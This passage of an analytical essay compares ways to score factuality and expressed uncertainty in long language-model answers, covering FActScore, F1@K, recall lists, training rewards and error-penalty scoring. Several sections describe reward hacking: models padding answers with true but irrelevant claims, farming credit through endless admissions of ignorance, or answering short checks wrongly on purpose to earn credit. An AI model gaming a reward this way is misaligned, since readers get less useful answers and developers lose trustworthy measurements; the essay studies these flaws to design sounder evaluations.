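The fully trained model scores 50% of the way from chance to perfect on biographies, and 47% of the way on each of the other two sets. By this measure, it expresses uncertainty in the right places about equally well on all three, and the large differences in raw UA mostly reflect how often the original model was wrong.

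This comparison assumes that the model would fail a short question about a point exactly when its original long answer got the point wrong, because UA comes from short questions and the chance level from long answers. Models are usually more accurate on short questions, as Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found, so the true chance level is probably lower and LoGU's advantage larger. But the trained model may express doubt about points more obscure than those in the original answers, which would raise the chance level. An evaluator could avoid the assumption by turning a random sample of the original claims into short questions and counting how many the model fails.

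Yang and colleagues conclude from the low UA of the prompting baselines that these models were only mimicking expressions of uncertainty. Given the chance levels, that seems too strong for the plain instruction, which beat chance by 15 to 20 points on every dataset. It fits the draft-and-revise method better, at least on biographies, where Mistral's UA of 57.4% was slightly below chance.

UA also depends on how many claims a model hedges, because hedging is more often justified when it is limited to the most doubtful claims. Yang and colleagues tested two methods that score each claim for uncertainty after the model has written it, and then had GPT-4 add doubt to the most uncertain tenth. One of them, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers repeatedly. It reached a UA of 83.1% on biographies, higher than LoGU's 80.7%, although Yang and colleagues write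 that LoGU leads on every dataset. The two figures are not directly comparable, because LoGU's model expressed doubt in 25% of its claims on biographies rather than 10%.

The limit of a tenth also makes the accuracy comparison lopsided. Even in the best case, where every claim Mistral hedged was wrong, hedging a tenth of its original biography claims would have raised its FA only from 38.8% to about 43%, far below 65.4%.

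### Changing the training recipe

Yang and colleagues also trained Mistral with targets of 40%, 60% and 80% uncertain claims, using only the supervised stage. They conclude that 20% works best. On biographies, FA was 54.5% with the 20% target, 51.8% with 40%, 52.9% with 60% and 47.0% with 80%. The results on the other datasets are less clear. Compared with the 20% target, the 40% target had slightly higher FA on WildHallu (79.7% against 79.2%), and the 60% target had a UA 0.1 points higher on LongFact.

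The target could have little effect on LongFact, because only about 14% of the original claims there were incorrect. Rewriting all the incorrect claims would usually leave an answer below even the 20% target. FA on LongFact still varied between 87.3% and 88.6%, which suggests that differences of about a point elsewhere may be noise. 20% was the lowest target tested, so a 10% target might have done better still.

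A higher target also means fewer deletions. At 80%, a typical biography in the training data would keep all its incorrect claims, rewritten as expressions of doubt. The lower FA at that setting is some further evidence that deleting claims contributed to the gains, but the results don't fall steadily enough to be conclusive.

Preference training alone, without the supervised stage, produced another conflict between the measures. FA on biographies was higher than with both stages, at 68.7% against 65.4% for Mistral and 74.8% against 71.4% for Llama. But UA was lower for both models on all three datasets, and Yang and colleagues report that models trained this way don't express uncertainty effectively. Someone choosing by FA on biographies would have picked the version that is worse at expressing uncertainty, which is the paper's main task.

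Yang and colleagues also tested whether the training data must come from the model itself. They trained Llama on data built from Mistral's answers, which contain Mistral's mistakes. After both stages, its FA on biographies was 69.2%, against 71.4% with its own data and 51.9% before training. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on matching the expressions of uncertainty to gaps in Llama's own knowledge. The two models may lack knowledge about many of the same obscure people, or Llama may have learned to leave out, in general, the kinds of detail that are often wrong.

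### What the human raters saw

Three computer science graduates rated Mistral's answers to 100 questions for helpfulness and fluency, on a scale from 1 to 5. They compared the original model, the plain instruction, and the fully trained model with targets of 20% and 60% uncertain claims. Their agreement was substantial (kappa of 0.76). The version with the 20% target was rated the most helpful, and its fluency was rated slightly below the original's. Both ratings were noticeably lower with the 60% target. The raters said that a well-placed admission of uncertainty could draw attention to an important gap, such as a missing birth date.

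The helpfulness ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. Yang and colleagues highlighted each claim as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and told the raters to judge helpfulness by the proportions of the three. The instructions also said uncertainty was generally better than incorrect information on critical points. Under these rules, an answer with fewer errors should get a higher rating almost automatically, so the high agreement is unsurprising. Ordinary readers have no highlighting, so they can't see which errors a trained model has avoided, and they may notice the hedges more than the improved accuracy.

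The fluency ratings depend less on the highlighting, because the raters judged how smoothly the text read. Their decline at 60% is therefore fairly good evidence that heavy hedging makes an answer unpleasant to read, at least in the style these models learned.

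## Guarding against answers that say too little or pad

A model can raise its factual accuracy (FA) and cut its count of incorrect claims by leaving out much of what the reader wanted to know, as LoGU's trained model did in its biographies. An evaluation therefore needs a fourth number for coverage, which is how much of the expected content the answer states correctly. Coverage is harder to measure than accuracy because there is rarely a complete list of what a good answer should contain.

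### Counting supported claims

The simplest measure of coverage is S, the average number of supported claims per answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) call it the "detail level" and prefer it to a recall score, because recall needs a target number of claims and they consider the usual target semi-arbitrary.

Min and colleagues recommended publishing FActScore with the abstention rate and the average number of facts. Two open models in their tests, Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B, had almost the same score, but Vicuna gave about 51 facts per biography and Alpaca 17. Vicuna also declined almost a quarter of the requests and Alpaca none.

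S doesn't measure whether the facts are important. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. S also has no natural scale, since twelve facts may be plenty for an obscure painter but very few for a head of state.

### FActScore's penalty for short answers

The code that Min (2023) released for FActScore multiplies an answer's accuracy by a penalty if the answer contains few facts. For an answer with n facts, supported or not, the multiplier is:

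exp(1 − 10/n) if n is 10 or less, and 1 otherwise

| Facts in the answer | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.78 |
| 10 or more | 1 |

The constant defaults to 10 facts, or about two sentences, and users can change it or turn the penalty off. The penalty stops a model from getting a top score by giving one safe fact per answer. At the default setting, an answer with ten facts gets the same multiplier as one with sixty.

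Because the penalty's n includes false facts, adding five of them to an answer with five true facts raises the score from 0.37 to 0.50. The code also leaves answers with no facts out of the average, so under the penalty a model that can state only three facts with certainty may do better by declining to answer. The code returns the score with and without the penalty, and papers should specify which one they report.

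### F1@K and the choice of K

*Long-form factuality in large language models* combines accuracy with an estimate of recall in a score called F1@K, where K is the number of supported facts the evaluator wants:

Precision: P = S / (S + N), which is the same as FA

Recall: R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

Answers A and B from the first section show how much depends on K. The same model wrote both, but B expressed doubt about six of the points that A stated firmly.

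| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims (S) | 16 | 12 |
| Incorrect claims (N) | 4 | 2 |
| Precision | 80% | 86% |
| Recall at K = 10 | 100% | 100% |
| F1@10 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Recall at K = 40 | 40% | 30% |
| F1@40 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

B scores higher at K = 10, because both answers have more than enough facts and B is more precise, but A scores higher at K = 40. They tie at K = 13, so whether the hedging improved the answer depends on whether the reader wanted more or fewer than 13 facts.

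K also determines how sure a model should be before it makes a claim. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (S + N + K), and another firm claim raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1@K. For answer A at K = 40, that threshold is only 27%, so adding claims that are wrong almost three times out of four would still raise the expected score. Once S reaches K, recall can't rise, and a new claim helps only if it raises FA. F1@K therefore encourages guessing when K is large and stopping early when K is small.

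Many evaluators set K to the median number of claims that the tested models make, so a model's score depends on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues calculated F1@K for the same answers with the medians from several groups of models. One group included five versions of a model whose training had left it answering in a few words, and the group's median for biographies was 5. The median from a single model was 29. The untrained Llama model's F1@K was 0.442 at K = 5 and 0.331 at K = 29.

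The order of the methods hardly changed with K in that study, and the SAFE researchers also found rankings fairly stable when K is large enough. But a small change in K can still affect a conclusion. Adding one more training run to the group would have raised K from 20 to 23 for biographies, and the study's only statistically significant gain in F1@K disappears at K = 23.

It is better to choose K before seeing any answers, based on how much detail readers want, and to publish results for at least two values. Scores from papers that use different values aren't comparable. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses 32 for one dataset and 64 for two others.

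### Recall against a list of expected facts

A more direct method is to list the facts that a good answer should include and count how many of them it states. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build such lists automatically. Their pipeline retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them with a language model, and merges near-duplicates. A judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. The pipeline combines the ratings into an importance score:

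Importance = α × (relevance − 1)/4 + β × (salience − 1)/4

Weighted recall = importance of the listed facts that the answer covers / importance of all listed facts

The weights α and β set how much each rating counts. Suppose both are 1 and the list for a scientist's biography has three facts (an invented example):

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a Nobel Prize | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
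| Ran a university department | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Kept bees | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |

An answer that mentions only the prize has a plain recall of 33% and a weighted recall of 53%. An answer that mentions the department and the bees but not the prize has a plain recall of 67% and a weighted recall of 47%. Most readers would agree with weighted recall, which ranks the first answer higher.

Jafari and colleagues tested six fairly old models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Plain recall was 3% to 11% on biographies, 30% to 44% on LongFact, and 4% to 9% on LongForm, a set of requests that a language model wrote from existing documents. The models covered a larger share of the facts when the researchers shortened the lists to the most important ones.

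They also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. That is true for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

The very low recall on biographies may be partly due to the lists of facts used to measure it. The extraction prompt asks for facts that give new insights or "something unusual about the topic", which a sensible short biography might well leave out. Precision on biographies was also suspiciously low, at 6% to 14%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 8% on these biographies, but 35% when Amatya and colleagues used web searches to check its biographies of a different set of people. Jafari and colleagues check claims only against the documents they retrieved for the question, so many of the rejected claims are probably true.

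The comparison between models is more useful than the absolute figures. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every fact on the list, while GPT-4o mini made 5.2. Flash-Lite's recall was less than two points higher (44.4% against 42.6%), and its precision was ten points lower (28.6% against 38.6%).

In some narrow fields, an evaluator can list nearly all the relevant facts. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, asked models to explain Formula 1 decisions, such as when to change tyres, and derived the relevant facts from the official timing data. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of six leading models (89%), but it covered only 46% of the facts and ranked last when Santillana combined precision and coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first, with 82% precision and 84% coverage.

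In English, Grok covered 84% of the facts and came first, so one model can be terse in one setting and thorough in another. When the models were asked to state every fact they could support, average coverage in English fell from 60% to 47%, and only two of the five models tested this way improved.

### Five training methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues' comparison of training methods shows what can happen when precision is the only measure. They applied five published methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

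- FLAME trains the model to prefer its more precise answers.
- FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad, using F1@100 for the answers.
- KnowRL uses reinforcement learning on short questions, with credit for declining to answer.
- FactGRPO, Chen and colleagues' method, rewards accuracy in long answers.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question and adds the estimate to the prompt.

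The table gives the results for biographies. The last two columns give credit only for supported claims that a language model also judged relevant to the request.

| | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant only | F1@20, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
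| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

FAITH has the highest precision, but its biographies contain an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. It also scores far below the rest on F1@20. Its training data consist of short questions with short answers, and after the first training stage the average biography had shrunk from 274 words to 3.

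All five methods produced models that made fewer supported claims per biography than the untrained model. The only significant improvements were in FAITH's precision and in FactGRPO's F1@20 on relevant claims, which rose by 0.017, a gain that disappears at K = 23. On the short questions in TruthfulQA, FAITH lost about 25 points of accuracy and FactGRPO about 18.

This is good evidence that published gains don't transfer easily to a common test, but it doesn't prove that the methods fail at full scale. Amatya and colleagues trained each model only once, with small add-on adapters instead of updating all the weights. They trained FactGRPO for about a tenth of its published number of steps.

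### Answers with no claims

FAITH is also the model from the first section whose precision on Alpaca-Fact, a set of general fact-seeking instructions, rose from 10.1% to 78.1% when Amatya and colleagues left out its empty answers. Dividing 10.1 by 78.1 shows that the higher figure describes only about 13% of its answers, the ones that contained any claims.

KnowRL's published accuracy measure has the same problem, because it leaves out questions that the model declines. Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 questions from SimpleQA. By that measure, accuracy rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7% after, close to the published gain. But the model declined 93% of the questions after training, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

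A fair ranking should therefore include every prompt for every model, and an answer with no firm claims should score zero on any measure that includes coverage, as it does under F1@K. Scoring its accuracy as zero is harder to justify, since the answer contains no errors. If an evaluator leaves such answers out of FA, the share of answers that do make firm claims should appear next to it. Pooling the claims from all answers doesn't avoid the issue, because an empty answer adds nothing to either total and so drops out unnoticed. (An answer that consists only of "I don't know" makes no firm claims either, but it does add to U. The next section covers how much credit it should get.)

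### Padding with true but irrelevant claims

Measures that reward more supported claims can also reward padding. If the model adds ten true but general remarks about the person's profession to answer A, S rises from 16 to 26, FA from 80% to 87%, and F1@40 from 0.53 to 0.74, while N stays at 4. The reader learns nothing more about the person. Recall against a list of expected facts would stay the same, which is a strong argument for using such a list where possible.

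Chen and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Their published reward for reinforcement learning tries to prevent both very short answers and padding. T is the number of all extracted claims, supported or not:

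Reward = S / (1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 if not. The weights on detail and relevance are λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

Chen and colleagues added the 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but as Amatya and colleagues point out, it also favours longer answers. The term equals FA × T / (1 + T), so at 80% accuracy it is 0.67 for 5 claims, 0.76 for 20 and 0.78 for 50. This is useful against very short answers, since a single correct claim earns only 0.5 and ten correct claims earn 0.91. But any true claim raises the term, even an irrelevant one. (A later section covers rewards that charge for each claim.)

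Chen and colleagues argue for the full reward because each part blocks a shortcut the others leave open. Getting one fact right is much easier than getting fifty right, so a reward for precision alone encourages short answers. If the reward covered only precision and detail, a model could score highly by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question. Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaging over six datasets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

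| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for accuracy and detail produced the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but the lowest win rate as judged by GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained many true general statements that had little to do with the question. An evaluator who reported only precision and the number of supported claims would still have chosen this version. Chen and colleagues use the version rewarded for accuracy and relevance as their main model, but they had no human raters,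 so the case for this choice depends on automatic judges.

Amatya and colleagues are more sceptical of the relevance term. With μ at 0.1, it can add at most 0.1 to the reward, while the accuracy term can reach almost 1. They trained one version without the relevance term. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, that model gave mostly facts about what garden designers do, and the accuracy term for its answer was 0.93. Restoring the relevance term made no measurable difference in their short training runs. But in Chen and colleagues' much longer run, which used the same weight, the win rate rose by eleven points, so the term may need more training to have an effect.

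Amatya and colleagues describe the padding as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward. The biography results only weakly support this. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, and the rate ranged from 36% to 46% across all the methods that wrote long answers. The reward does give credit for padding, but this training run doesn't seem to have made padding more common in biographies.

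Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that F1@K can also miss a loss of quality. They trained Qwen2.5-14B with several rewards, including one based only on how likely the model's claims were to be true. On Factory, a set of difficult prompts, training with that reward raised F1@64 from 0.262 to 0.296, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 15% of the time.

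A mixed reward did much better, with an F1@64 of 0.309 and a win rate of 66%. Half of the reward still depended on likely truth, and the other half on a checklist of facts for each question. Li and colleagues built the checklists by sampling the original model eight times and keeping the important claims that Wikipedia supported. These checklists work well for training but would be a poor test of coverage, because they contain only facts the model could already produce.

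### Filtering out irrelevant claims

When Amatya and colleagues gave credit only for relevant claims, the precision of every model that wrote long answers fell, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. The untrained model lost about as much as the others, so factuality training is not the only cause of padding. The ranking on Alpaca-Fact also changed, as FactGRPO fell from the highest precision (62.4%) to a tie with KnowRL for the lowest among the long-answer models (47.1%).

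These drops are probably too large, because the filter also removes relevant claims. Among the hand-labelled claims on which both annotators agreed, they judged 99% of those the filter kept to be relevant, but only 55% of those it removed to be irrelevant. SAFE's relevance check had a similar fault. Evaluators who use such a filter should therefore check a sample of the removed claims by hand for each model, and publish the scores with and without the filter.

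The evaluator also has to decide how irrelevant claims affect FA. With the ten general remarks added, answer A has 16 relevant supported claims, 10 irrelevant ones and 4 errors. Counting the irrelevant claims as supported gives 87%, leaving them out of the calculation gives 80%, and keeping them in the denominator without credit gives 53%. The 80% is the easiest to interpret because it is the share of relevant claims that are supported. The number of irrelevant claims can go in a separate column.

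## Setting the credit for uncertainty against the price of an error

A model that says more often gives the reader more correct claims and more false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many correct claims a reader would give up to avoid one error. A combined score makes the evaluator choose that number:

Score = S − cN + bU

The price of an error, c, is the number of correct claims that one incorrect claim cancels. The credit for uncertainty, b, is the number of points for one uncertain claim. Answer A from the earlier examples has 16 supported claims and 4 incorrect ones, so with c = 3 and b = 0 it scores 16 − 3 × 4 = 4. An empty answer scores zero, so a negative score means that, at the chosen c, the reader would be better off with no answer.

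### When a firm claim pays

Suppose a model has a probability p of being right about a claim. If it states the claim firmly, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses c points with probability 1 − p, so its expected score changes by:

p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

If it expresses doubt instead, it gains b. A firm claim is the better choice when p(1 + c) − c is greater than b, which rearranges to:

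p > (b + c) / (1 + c)

With no credit for doubt, this confidence threshold is simply c / (1 + c).

| Error price (c) | Threshold with b = 0 | With b = 0.25 | With b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 92.5% | 95% |

Giving credit b for expressed doubt raises the confidence threshold for stating a claim outright, because a model loses that credit when it states the claim. At b = 1 the threshold reaches 100%, so b has to be below 1 for a model to state anything it isn't certain of.

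The next table scores the three example answers without credit for expressed uncertainty. Answer B hedges six of A's points, and answer C is the long one.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims (S) | 16 | 12 | 45 |
| Incorrect claims (N) | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Uncertain claims (U) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Score at c = 1 | 12 | 10 | 40 |
| Score at c = 3 | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| Score at c = 9 | −20 | −6 | 0 |

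B overtakes A at c = 2, because its hedges removed four correct claims but also two errors. C is ahead throughout, but at c = 9 it only ties with an empty answer. A credit of b = 0.25 would add 1.5 points to B in each row without changing the rankings.

When b is zero, an answer scores above zero exactly when its factual accuracy (FA) is above the confidence threshold. It breaks even when c, the penalty for an error, equals FA / (1 − FA), and a higher penalty makes its score negative. C is 90% accurate, so it breaks even at c = 9, and A is 80% accurate, so it breaks even at c = 4.

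FA also implies a penalty for errors, but the penalty varies between answers. A new claim raises expected FA only if its probability of being right exceeds the answer's current FA, so maximizing FA is like deducting four correct claims for each error in A and nine in C. Under the combined score with c = 3, a claim that is 85% likely to be right adds an expected 0.4 points to either answer.

The combined score still grows with length, so it rewards padding whatever the penalty for an error. S should therefore include only relevant claims, or only facts from a list of expected content.

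### Break-even prices in LoGU

If one system makes more correct claims than another and also more errors, the two tie at some price. With b = 0, that price is:

Break-even c = difference in S / difference in N

The claim counts that Yang and colleagues published for Mistral before and after the full LoGU training give three very different break-even prices.

| Average per answer | Bios | WildHallu | LongFact |
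|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims lost through training | 5.4 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| Errors removed by training | 21.4 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Break-even price | 0.25 | 0.39 | 2.7 |

On biographies, the trained model is better for anyone who gives an error at least a quarter of the weight of a correct claim, which must be nearly everyone. The result on WildHallu is similar. On LongFact, the original model is better unless an error outweighs 2.7 correct claims, even though the trained model scores better on FA on all three datasets.

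On LongFact, training removed a net total of about nine firm claims per answer, and about 73% of them were correct. FA rose because this was lower than the original model's FA of 86%. A reader who thinks one error cancels out one correct claim would want to keep any claim that is more than 50% likely to be right, and would regard most of that removal as a loss.

| Score with b = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 | c = 9 |
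|---|---|---|---|
| Bios, original | −10.2 | −66.0 | −233.4 |
| Bios, trained | 5.8 | −7.3 | −46.6 |
| WildHallu, original | 12.5 | −4.1 | −54.0 |
| WildHallu, trained | 15.4 | 8.4 | −12.5 |
| LongFact, original | 23.9 | 14.8 | −12.6 |
| LongFact, trained | 19.7 | 15.5 | 3.0 |

At c = 3, the trained model's biographies score much higher than the original model's, but still below zero. A break-even penalty can therefore rank two systems without establishing that either is worth using.

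The same calculation settles the cases in LoGU where FA and the error count disagreed. On LongFact, the plain instruction to express uncertainty led to slightly fewer errors than training did, but also seven or eight fewer correct claims. It is the better choice only if an error counts for more than about 30 correct claims. On WildHallu, the few-shot prompt added about 6 correct claims and 1.8 errors per answer, which is an improvement if an error counts for less than about 3.3 correct claims.

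A break-even price can be imprecise because it is one difference divided by another. If the true reduction in errors on LongFact were 2.0 per answer instead of 2.46, the break-even price would be 3.3 instead of 2.7. An evaluator who has the individual answers can estimate an interval for the price by resampling whole prompts.

These comparisons give the trained model no credit for expressing doubt. At c = 1 it scores 4.1 points below the original on LongFact, and it expresses doubt 5.35 times per answer, so a credit of b = 0.77 for each expression would make the scores equal. That credit is very high, because "I am not sure when the bridge opened" would earn more than three quarters as much as the correct date, and the model should then state a date only if it is at least about 89% sure.

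Nearly half of those doubts were also misplaced, since the model's uncertain accuracy on LongFact was 54.6%. If only the well-placed ones earned credit, there would be about 2.9 per answer, and each would have to be worth 1.4 correct claims to close the gap. (This is approximate, because uncertain accuracy leaves out vague remarks.)

### Credit that a model can farm

A flat credit for expressing uncertainty is fairly safe in a test with a fixed list of short questions, because a model can earn it only once per question. A long answer has no fixed list of points to cover, and the model lacks information about a practically unlimited number of points on any subject.

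A biography could add that the model isn't sure of the woman's shoe size, her neighbours' names or the colour of her first car. With b = 0.25, forty such sentences would raise answer A's score at c = 3 from 4 to 14. An answer with no facts and 121 admissions of ignorance would beat answer C. Every sentence in it would be sincere, so checking the claims would not expose the problem.

A model that was never trained on the score has had no incentive to do this, but it will still gain points if it hedges at length. The danger is greatest when developers use the score as a training reward, because a model can then learn whatever behavior raises it.

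The simplest fix is to set b to zero. Expressed uncertainty then earns no credit, so a model can't raise its score by padding its answer with it. But an answer that omits a birth date then scores the same as one that expresses uncertainty about it, although LoGU's human raters valued such admissions when they concerned something important. An evaluator who sets b to zero should therefore report the uncertainty-expressed rate and uncertain accuracy separately.

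Another repair is to give credit only where the model would have been wrong, and to charge for doubt where it would have been right. Let the charge be d. If a model has a probability p of being right about a point, the expected value of expressing doubt about it is:

b(1 − p) − dp

The best choice depends on the size of the charge. Suppose c = 3 and both b and d are 0.25. If the model is 60% sure of a point, stating it firmly has an expected value of −0.6, expressing doubt has −0.05, and leaving it out has zero. The model does best to leave out any point it is between 50% and 75% sure of, though readers would probably find a hedge most useful in that range.

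Setting d = b/c removes the gap. The charge falls to 0.083, so expressing doubt about the 60% point has an expected score of 0.05, which is better than leaving the point out. Expressing doubt is then the best choice when the probability that a claim is correct is below c / (1 + c), and stating it firmly is best when the probability is above that. This threshold is the same as it would be with no credit for doubt.

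Conditional credit doesn't stop the shoe-size problem, because the model really can't give the shoe size and would earn b for expressing uncertainty about it. It also depends on testing each doubt with a short question, which can give a wrong picture of what a model can state in a long answer. If the score is a training reward, the model could also gain by giving wrong answers to short questions it could answer correctly. Testing a fixed copy of the model from before training would prevent this, but that copy wouldn't reflect anything the model has learned since.

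A fixed list of required points, like the aspects in UNCLE, limits how much credit a model can farm by expressing doubt. If only doubts about listed points can earn credit, a list of 20 points can yield at most 20b. At b = 0.25, an answer that doubts everything scores 5, which is still more than answer A scores at c = 3, so it is better to combine the list with conditional credit. False claims about points that aren't on the list must still count toward N, or the model could be careless about them without penalty. The main drawback is that someone has to decide what belongs on the list, which is hard for open-ended requests.

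A quota of free hedges comes from research on image captioning. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training a model to write long, detailed captions. A judge model compares each caption with a reference caption, checks the differences against the image, and labels the errors. This gives a reward R between 0 and 1. To discourage vague captions, the method then multiplies the reward by a penalty (k here stands for the paper's own constant):

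R × exp(−k × max(0, hedges − free hedges))

Phrases such as "possibly", "might be" and "A or B" count as hedges. The number of hedges allowed without penalty depends on the caption's length. If k were 0.1 and three hedges were allowed, a caption with eight would keep 61% of its reward.

The quota allows some natural uncertainty, but it ignores whether a hedge is well placed. A model can use its unpenalized hedges on claims it would get right anyway, and a model with little information about an obscure person may need far more hedges than the quota permits. The captioning model has the image as input, so its hedges are more often avoidable than those of a model answering from memory. To use the formula with S − cN, the penalty has to be subtracted rather than applied as a multiplier, because S − cN can be negative and multiplying a score of −10 by 0.61 would raise it to −6.1.

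For open-ended answers, setting b to zero is the safest of these repairs because it is the only one that stops farming without needing a list of required points or a limit on useful hedges. If such a list exists, a small conditional credit for the listed points is better because it rewards answers that disclose an important gap.

The captioning experiments also directly test the effect of raising the penalty for errors. The judge sorted errors into three levels of severity, and the researchers trained versions of the model with different penalties for the two more serious levels.

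| Penalties, from mild to severe errors | False claims per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Heavier penalties led to fewer false claims and more omissions, as the threshold formula predicts. The first increase removed about 2.1 false claims for each extra omission, and the second removed slightly fewer, about 1.8. These figures come from 160 images and an automatic judge whose labels three experts found correct 87% of the time, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact rates. Rewards based on a single overall grade for the caption did worse, because the model learned to write much shorter captions that left out more.

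### The case against grading on accuracy alone

The argument for penalizing errors comes mainly from work on short questions. In the paper behind OpenAI's post on hallucination, Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks reward it. A benchmark that counts only right answers gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Guessing a stranger's birthday therefore offers a 1 in 365 chance of a point, which is better than the certain zero for declining to answer. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that says "I don't know" when unsure.

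Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty, and giving partial credit for appropriate uncertainty. They note that some exams for people have long done something similar. Their main point is that the benchmarks developers compete on must adopt this scoring, because a few special tests of honesty would have little effect beside hundreds of others that reward guessing.

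In the SimpleQA results from the first section, o4-mini gave two more right answers per 100 questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini but 49 more wrong ones, so even a small penalty per error, anything above about 0.04, reverses their ranking. At c = 1, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, both lower than the 0 a model would get by declining every question.

"Accuracy" in this argument is the share of all questions, including those the model declines, that it gets right, whereas FA leaves out uncertain claims. By the FA formula, o4-mini scores 24% and gpt-5-thinking-mini 46%, so FA already favours the more cautious model. In long answers, the incentive to guess comes instead from coverage measures such as F1@K with a large K.

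The arithmetic behind the argument is hard to dispute, but whether changing the benchmarks would change the models is less certain. OpenAI itself writes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, supports the reform and notes that four widely used benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, give no credit for declining to answer. But Ravikumar calls the reform necessary but not sufficient, and accepts that training for honesty has already narrowed the gap without any change to the benchmarks.

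The best evidence in Ravikumar's paper concerns training rewards. Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made models more likely to call tools that they didn't have, although the training involved no tools. Ravikumar's explanation is that a model learns always to produce something when the reward gives no credit for declining. That seems plausible, and it supports changing the scoring of any benchmark that developers also train on. The finding is weaker evidence about leaderboards that only rank finished models.

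Faulty answer keys distort scores more when wrong answers carry a higher penalty. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU questions and in 57% of its virology questions. If each error led the grader to mark a right answer wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 93.5 points out of 100 under ordinary grading but only 35 with a penalty of c = 9. On the virology questions, it would score below zero even at c = 1. A benchmark therefore needs a cleaner answer key before it can use a high penalty.

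The other main difficulty is that no single penalty for an error suits every use. Ravikumar limits the proposed scoring to questions with discrete answers and leaves open how to score long answers, in which a model can also give part of the information.

### Net scores in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic already penalizes errors in some of its published results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a net score on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that the model must answer from memory. The score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, and abstentions count as zero. This is the combined score with c = 1 and b = 0.

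Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, which is within the margin of error of Mythos 5's score and above every other Claude model's. It gives more correct answers than Mythos 5 but also makes more errors, and the two roughly cancel out when the penalty for an error is 1. At any clearly higher penalty, Mythos 5 would be the better model.

A net score can't be recalculated for a different error penalty without the shares of correct, incorrect and abstained answers. With a penalty of c = 1, a model that never abstains scores 0.57 by answering 78.5% of questions correctly and 21.5% incorrectly. A model that abstains on 20% gets the same score with 68.5% correct and 11.5% incorrect. At c = 3, the first would score 0.14 and the second 0.34. Anthropic's card charts all three shares, which is the right way to report such a score.

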